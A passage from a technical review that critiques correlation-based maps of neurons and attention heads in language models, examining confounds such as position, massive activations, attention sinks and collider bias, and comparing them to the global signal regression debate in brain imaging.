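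Randomization doesn't require a formula for how position affects activations, whereas Chen and colleagues had to assume a logarithmic one. It also works for aspects of position that nobody has measured. But it can't be used on existing texts such as mathematics problems, because changing a problem's length changes the problem.

Matching by length works for existing material. In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that words with specific meanings, such as "Newton", affect a model's answers more than vague words like "he" do. The specific words' vectors also vary less from sentence to sentence. Rare words often consist of more tokens, which might explain both patterns, but both remained when the team kept only two-token words.

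To compare vectors across sentences, Cho and colleagues also put all 800 words into the same slots in 128 sentences, so that every word appeared in the same positions and contexts. Some of the sentences were ungrammatical, but the results were similar without them.

Matching discards data and may leave an unusual sample. Common words are often single tokens, so the two-token words in a category of common words are probably rarer than its typical members. Matching on token length may therefore have reduced differences in word frequency too.

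Neither control would remove a correlation between two activations that both vary with position. Shuffling the objects makes position useless for identifying them, but each object's vector still encodes its place in the list. To remove such a correlation, researchers could average each activation at each position over many texts and subtract that average before comparing activations. Unlike a linear regression on position, this would also capture the abrupt change that many outlier dimensions show after the first token. It would not correct latents that track position within a sentence, because sentences begin at different positions in different texts. Those latents need separate averages by distance from the start of the sentence. If one latent gets its positional signal from another, the subtraction would also remove the correlation produced by that real connection, which only an intervention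 could then reveal.

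## Correlation maps of attention heads and neurons

Neuroscientists often map the brain by recording many regions at once and correlating each pair over time. In the resulting functional connectivity map, the regions are nodes and the correlations are edges. Several groups now make such maps of neural networks, with neurons or attention heads as nodes and tokens in place of time. In *Functional Connectomes of Neural Networks*, Songdechakraiwut and Wu (2025) correlated neurons in simple feed-forward networks across input examples. They list partial correlation, which can adjust for a common cause, as an option, but use ordinary Pearson correlation because it is fast and easy to interpret.

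In a transformer, many edges in a correlation map can't be direct connections. The heads in a layer run in parallel, so when the model reads a fixed text, they can't affect each other, and any real correlation between them must come from common causes. The same is true of two coordinates of the residual stream after a given layer. The important distinction is between a specific common cause, such as a topic that both heads respond to, and one that affects nearly everything, such as the first token.

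### Graph probing

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, correlated every pair of residual-stream coordinates in one layer over the tokens of a text. They made about 10,000 of these maps per model from web texts of 256 to 1,024 tokens. They then trained small networks and linear models to predict a text's perplexity from its map. In GPT-2, Pythia-160M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, the maps explained 85% to 91% of the variance in perplexity on new texts, while the activations explained 39% to 43%. Maps reduced to their strongest 1% of correlations still explained more than 60%. The maps were also better than activations at predicting when an artwork was released and where a place is.

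The correlations include the first token, where many models have massive activations. Suppose two coordinates are unrelated at all other tokens, and let $a_i$ and $a_j$ be their values at the first token, in standard deviations of their other values. Over $n$ tokens, their correlation is about

$$r\approx\frac{a_ia_j}{\sqrt{(n+a_i^2)(n+a_j^2)}}.$$

In a text of 512 tokens, two coordinates that are each 23 standard deviations from their typical value at the first token have a correlation of about 0.5. Each has a correlation of about 0.7 with any coordinate that deviates much further at that token.

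The first token's vector is nearly the same in every text, so it would give every map the same hubs, which are the coordinates with the strongest connections overall. Zheng and colleagues found this pattern in two Qwen2.5 models, where nearly 40 of the top 50 hubs were hubs in every text. They compare this to the stable default network of the human brain, but massive activations could also produce it.

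They then set the top 1% of hubs to zero at all tokens in the middle layer of five Qwen2.5 models. Accuracy on MMLU fell by 45.4% in the smallest model and 69.8% in the largest, compared with less than 1% for random coordinates. If these are relative drops, they leave the models close to guessing, as happened when Sun, Chen and colleagues deleted four massive activations from LLaMA2-7B. Disabling the most active coordinates did less damage than disabling the hubs, which fits less well with the LLaMA2-7B result because the most active coordinates should include the massive ones. But a ranking by signed averages would miss those with large negative values, so this depends on how the team ranked them.

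Text length could also explain part of the success at predicting perplexity. By the formula above, two coordinates that are 20 standard deviations out have a correlation of 0.61 in a text of 256 tokens but 0.28 in one of 1,024. The map therefore depends on text length, and longer texts tend to have lower perplexity because the model has more context for the later tokens. Zheng and colleagues describe no control for length or the first token. Dropping the first token and using texts of equal length would test both explanations.

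Correlation maps can still be accurate predictors when a common cause produces the correlations. However, these concerns give reason to doubt the conclusion that the pattern of connections holds far richer information than the activations, because much of the extra information could be text length and the spread of each coordinate relative to one extreme value.

### Independent components

Another approach borrowed from brain imaging is independent component analysis, which splits many recorded signals into a smaller number of sources that are as independent as possible. It does this by looking for directions in which the data are far from a bell curve. Researchers call the units with large weights on one source a functional network.

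*Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applied this to the outputs of the feed-forward blocks in three models and found that similar networks recur across texts. In GPT-2, zeroing ten networks, which together contain less than 2% of the 9,216 outputs, lowered accuracy at judging whether a film review is positive from 91.6% to 54.4%. Zeroing a random 15% of the outputs lowered it only to 90.8%. In Qwen2.5-3B, zeroing ten networks reduced the score to zero on five of seven datasets. Guessing would score higher, so the model had presumably stopped producing usable answers.

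Massive activations would be easy for this method to find, because a signal that is near zero except at one token has a distribution very far from a bell curve. The feed-forward blocks also write most of them. Some of the networks may therefore consist largely of coordinates with massive activations, which would explain why these networks recur across texts and why the model breaks when they are removed. Comparing the coordinates in the networks with those that have massive activations would settle this, but nobody seems to have published the comparison.

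*FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) uses functional networks to test whether one model derives from another. The method extracts 64 networks from each model and tracks each network's average activity from token to token. It then correlates every network in one model with every network in the other, averages each correlation over ten texts, and reports the highest of the 4,096 results. Llama 2 7B scored 0.95 with its chat version. The chat version scored 0.30 and 0.21 with two models that have the same architecture but were trained from scratch on other data.

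The team used rank correlation because Pearson correlation can be spuriously high, and ranks also limit the influence of one extreme token. Ranks don't remove the effect of position, but the comparisons between unrelated models are a useful control. A cause shared by all transformers would raise those scores too, and they were all below 0.4. By contrast, the CKA score for the unrelated Qwen2.5-7B and GLM4-9B was 0.86. However, different model families often split text into different tokens, which could lower their rank correlations regardless of origin.

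Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Brain-like Functional Organization within Large Language Models*, instead looked for a match between language models and human brains. They extracted 64 typical patterns of activity over time from BERT and three Llama models, and used them to predict the brain activity of 59 people listening to the same story. The story is the intended common cause, but activity in both the model and the brain might also drift as the story goes on, which would make the two correlate regardless of content.

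### Synergy and small worlds among heads

*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) compared attention heads using the length of each head's output vector at each of 100 generated tokens. For every pair of heads, the researchers estimated how much information the two lengths carry about the lengths at the next token. Information is redundant if either head provides it alone, and synergistic if both are needed. The middle layers were relatively synergistic, and the early and late layers relatively redundant. Studies of the human brain had found a similar pattern, with association areas more synergistic and sensory and motor areas more redundant.

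If two heads follow a shared driver, either one reveals its value, so the driver would show up as redundancy. Output lengths may therefore follow a common signal most closely in the early and late layers. The team argues that the pattern isn't built into the architecture, because it was absent early in the training of Pythia-1B. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) repeats this argument. The argument rules out a driver that comes from the architecture alone, but not massive activations or attention sinks, which also develop during training.

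The interventions are stronger evidence that the synergistic heads matter. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads harmed mathematics performance more than adding noise to random heads, and adding noise to the most redundant heads did the least harm. However, most of the synergistic heads are in the middle layers, while the random heads come from all layers, so depth could explain the difference. Comparing the synergistic heads with random heads from the same layers would test whether synergy has an effect of its own.

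*Looking Inside LLMs* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares attention heads by their queries, averaged over the answer to each question, and connects the most similar pairs in a graph. It then measures whether the graph is a "small world", in which a node's neighbors tend to be connected to each other and short paths link most nodes. Its small-world index compares the graph with random graphs in which each node keeps its number of edges. The index was higher in models that did better on reasoning questions, and at later training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, which also did better on them.

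This comparison handles a single driver well. Suppose every head depends on the same driver with some strength, and the similarity of two heads is the product of their strengths. Connecting all pairs whose similarity exceeds a threshold then gives the only possible graph with those numbers of edges per node. The "random" graphs are therefore identical to it, and the index is exactly 1.

Several drivers can raise the index if each affects a different group of heads. For example, if each layer's heads share an input that other layers don't, they will form tight clusters. Huang and colleagues describe no adjustment for this. Their graphs may still be useful whatever causes the clusters, since using them to decide how much of each head and layer to prune gave up to 20% lower perplexity than rival methods.

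### A map that adjusts for common input

Li and colleagues also use the length of each head's output, but they make two maps. The first shows the plain correlations. For the second, which they treat as the main result, they regress each head's output length on the length of the residual stream before computing the correlations.

They tested the adjusted map on Llama 3.1 8B, where each layer's 32 heads form eight groups of four that share keys and values. They predicted in advance that heads in the same group would be more strongly correlated than other heads in the same layer. On about 50,000 tokens of varied text, the average absolute correlation was 0.360 within groups and 0.176 between them. They also ran an algorithm that divides the heads into communities with strong internal connections. On average, 79.5% of a group's heads landed in the same community, compared with 68.5% when the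 heads were shuffled within each layer.

The map picks up a real feature of the model, but that feature is a common cause. The four heads average the same value vectors, so when those vectors are long, all four outputs tend to be long. Heads in the same layer can't affect each other, so the 0.360 and the 0.176 both come from common causes. The test shows that the method detects common causes, including one that the adjustment doesn't remove, but not that it detects communication between heads.

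The second test used GPT-2 Small and the published circuit of 26 heads for sentences like the one about Mary and John. These heads have seven roles, such as copying the right name or detecting a repeated one. Li and colleagues used two measures to check whether heads with the same role fall into the same community. Normalized mutual information is 0 if knowing a head's community doesn't help predict its role, and 1 if the communities match the roles exactly. Purity is the share of heads that belong to the most common community for their role.

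| Grouping | Normalized mutual information | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted map | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Adjusted map | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Map of a network with random weights | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Unadjusted and adjusted maps, roles shuffled among the 26 heads | about 0.17 | about 0.66 |
| Layers 0–3, 4–7 and 8–11, ignoring activity | 0.57 | 0.88 |

The random network is too easy a baseline because its map has almost no community structure, and mutual information tends to rise by chance as the number of communities grows. The shuffled roles are a fairer comparison, and both maps still score clearly higher than they do.

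Depth is a bigger problem, because a map that merely connects heads at similar depths would seem to recover the circuit. For the last row, we cut the network's 12 layers into equal thirds, grouped the published list of heads accordingly, and applied the same two formulas. This grouping uses no activations, yet it matches the roles better than either map does. For example, the heads that detect repeated names are in layers 0 and 3, while all the heads that copy names are in layers 9 to 11. Shuffling the roles can't rule out depth as the explanation, because it also breaks the link between roles and depth. A harder test would be whether the map separates the three roles among the 13 circuit heads in layers 9 to 11.

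Heads in different layers can affect each other directly, so Li and colleagues also measured how strongly each head's output weights feed into the weights of later heads. The correlation between this measure and the adjusted map was only 0.075 in Llama 3.1 8B, falling from 0.173 in the early layers to 0.011 in the late ones. It was close to zero overall in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. The measure reflects potential rather than actual influence, but the low correlations give little reason to read the map as a record of direct connections. Li and colleagues note that the map can't distinguish direct interactions from shared upstream influences.

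### What the adjustment leaves behind

Li and colleagues describe the common input as everything that earlier layers have written to the residual stream, but their formula uses the stream's length at layer 0, before any block has written to it. In Llama, this is the length of the token's starting vector, which is the same wherever the token appears, so it can't capture position. It also can't capture massive activations, which form after the first block.

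Normalization removes the stream's length before the heads read it, so the length can only be a proxy for whatever else about the token drives the heads. Adjusting for a poor proxy removes only part of a correlation. This is consistent with the strong correlations within layers that remain in the adjusted maps of both GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, which Li and colleagues attribute to the shared stream.

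The adjustment also has a smaller effect than they suggest when they write that common input inflates correlations within a layer by orders of magnitude. The average correlation between groups in Llama is still 0.176 after the adjustment. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the original average was less than six times as large.

Li and colleagues describe no step that excludes first tokens. This probably matters much less here than in graph probing, because they correlate the lengths of head outputs, not raw coordinates. Once massive activations have formed, a head's output at the first token is usually short, but its length can't be less than zero, which limits how far it can fall below average. If it is two standard deviations below average in both heads, one token in a sequence of 2,048 adds only about 4/2,048, or 0.002, to their correlation. Attention sinks are a greater concern because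 they can shorten the outputs of many heads at the same later tokens, an effect that the stream's length at layer 0 doesn't measure.

An obvious fix is to use the length of the stream at a later layer, where massive activations are visible. But the heads have helped to produce that length, which makes it a collider. If all contributions to the stream are at right angles, its squared length is the sum of their squared lengths. Suppose $n$ contributions have squared lengths that vary independently and by equal amounts. Regressing each one on the total then creates a correlation of

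$$-\frac{1}{n-1}$$

between any two of them. With 32 contributions this is only −0.03. But if two heads each supply 40% of the variance in the total, their correlation becomes −0.67, although they are unrelated. The bias is therefore worst for the heads that write the most. For heads in different layers, the stream is also a mediator, so the regression could remove part of a real effect.

Layer 0 avoids both problems because it comes before every head, but it misses everything that develops later. For two heads in the same layer, the stream entering that layer is better because neither head has affected it yet. Researchers could regress on several principal components of its normalized vectors instead of on its length, but they would have to decide how many to include. Everything a head computes on a fixed text follows from what its layer receives, so adjusting for all of that input would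 leave nothing to correlate. Removing position and known outliers while keeping the rest seems reasonable, but that choice depends on which common causes the researchers find interesting.

### The dispute over the global signal

Li and colleagues compare their adjustment to global signal regression, a disputed step in brain imaging in which researchers average the signal over the whole brain and regress this average out of the signal at each point. The argument for it is that much of the global signal may be unrelated to specific connections. *Subcortical evidence for a contribution of arousal to fMRI studies* notes that brain-wide fluctuations, partly due to changes in alertness, can suggest functional connections where none exist.

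The case against it starts with arithmetic. Take two signals $x$ and $y$ and subtract their average from each:

$$x-\frac{x+y}{2}=\frac{x-y}{2},\qquad y-\frac{x+y}{2}=-\frac{x-y}{2}.$$

The two results are exact negatives of each other, so their correlation is −1 whatever it was before. With more signals, the effect on a typical pair is weaker, but the remainders still sum to zero at every moment, so some correlations must be negative, and these can be large. For example, if half of the brain follows one signal and the other half follows an independent signal of equal variance, the two halves are uncorrelated before the regression and perfectly anticorrelated after it.

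A landmark study in 2005 reported that the brain has two large networks whose activity moves in opposite directions. According to *Towards a consensus regarding global signal regression for resting state functional connectivity*, that study didn't address how global signal regression affected the result, and two 2009 papers that did gave opposite recommendations. *Attractor dynamics of a whole-cortex network model predicts emergence and structure* reports that in mice, too, correlations between regions of the cortex are mostly positive, and negative ones emerge between certain networks after the regression.

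The regression can also change the results of group comparisons. In *The perils of global signal regression for group comparisons*, Gotts, Saad and colleagues (2013) compared people with autism to matched controls and found that the regression changed the rank order of the correlations between regions and reversed the direction of differences between the two groups. Removing the global signal may also discard useful information. *Topography and behavioral relevance of the global signal in the human brain* found that individual differences in the signal's distribution over the brain resemble known brain networks and are related to cognition and life outcomes. In *The effect of global signal regression on DCM estimates of noise*, Almgren, Van de Steen and colleagues (2020) still saw little consensus in the debate.

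The global signal is the average of the same signals that researchers then correlate, so it is a common effect of them as well as a possible record of a common cause. The adjustment for attention heads instead uses the stream's length at layer 0, which isn't computed from the heads' outputs, so nothing forces the adjusted signals to cancel out. Li and colleagues still set all negative correlations to zero before looking for communities, partly to avoid the artifact known from brain imaging and partly because their algorithm can't use negative values. This may discard real information, such as which pairs of heads tend to be active at different times.

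The warning about group comparisons does apply here. Li and colleagues also compare GPT-2 Small with Pythia-160M, which has the same number of layers and heads but was trained differently, and conclude from their adjusted maps that training shapes how the heads are organized. If the stream's length predicts the heads' activity better in one model than in the other, the regression will remove more from that model's map and create a difference between the two maps. Comparing the unadjusted maps as well would show whether the difference depends on the adjustment.
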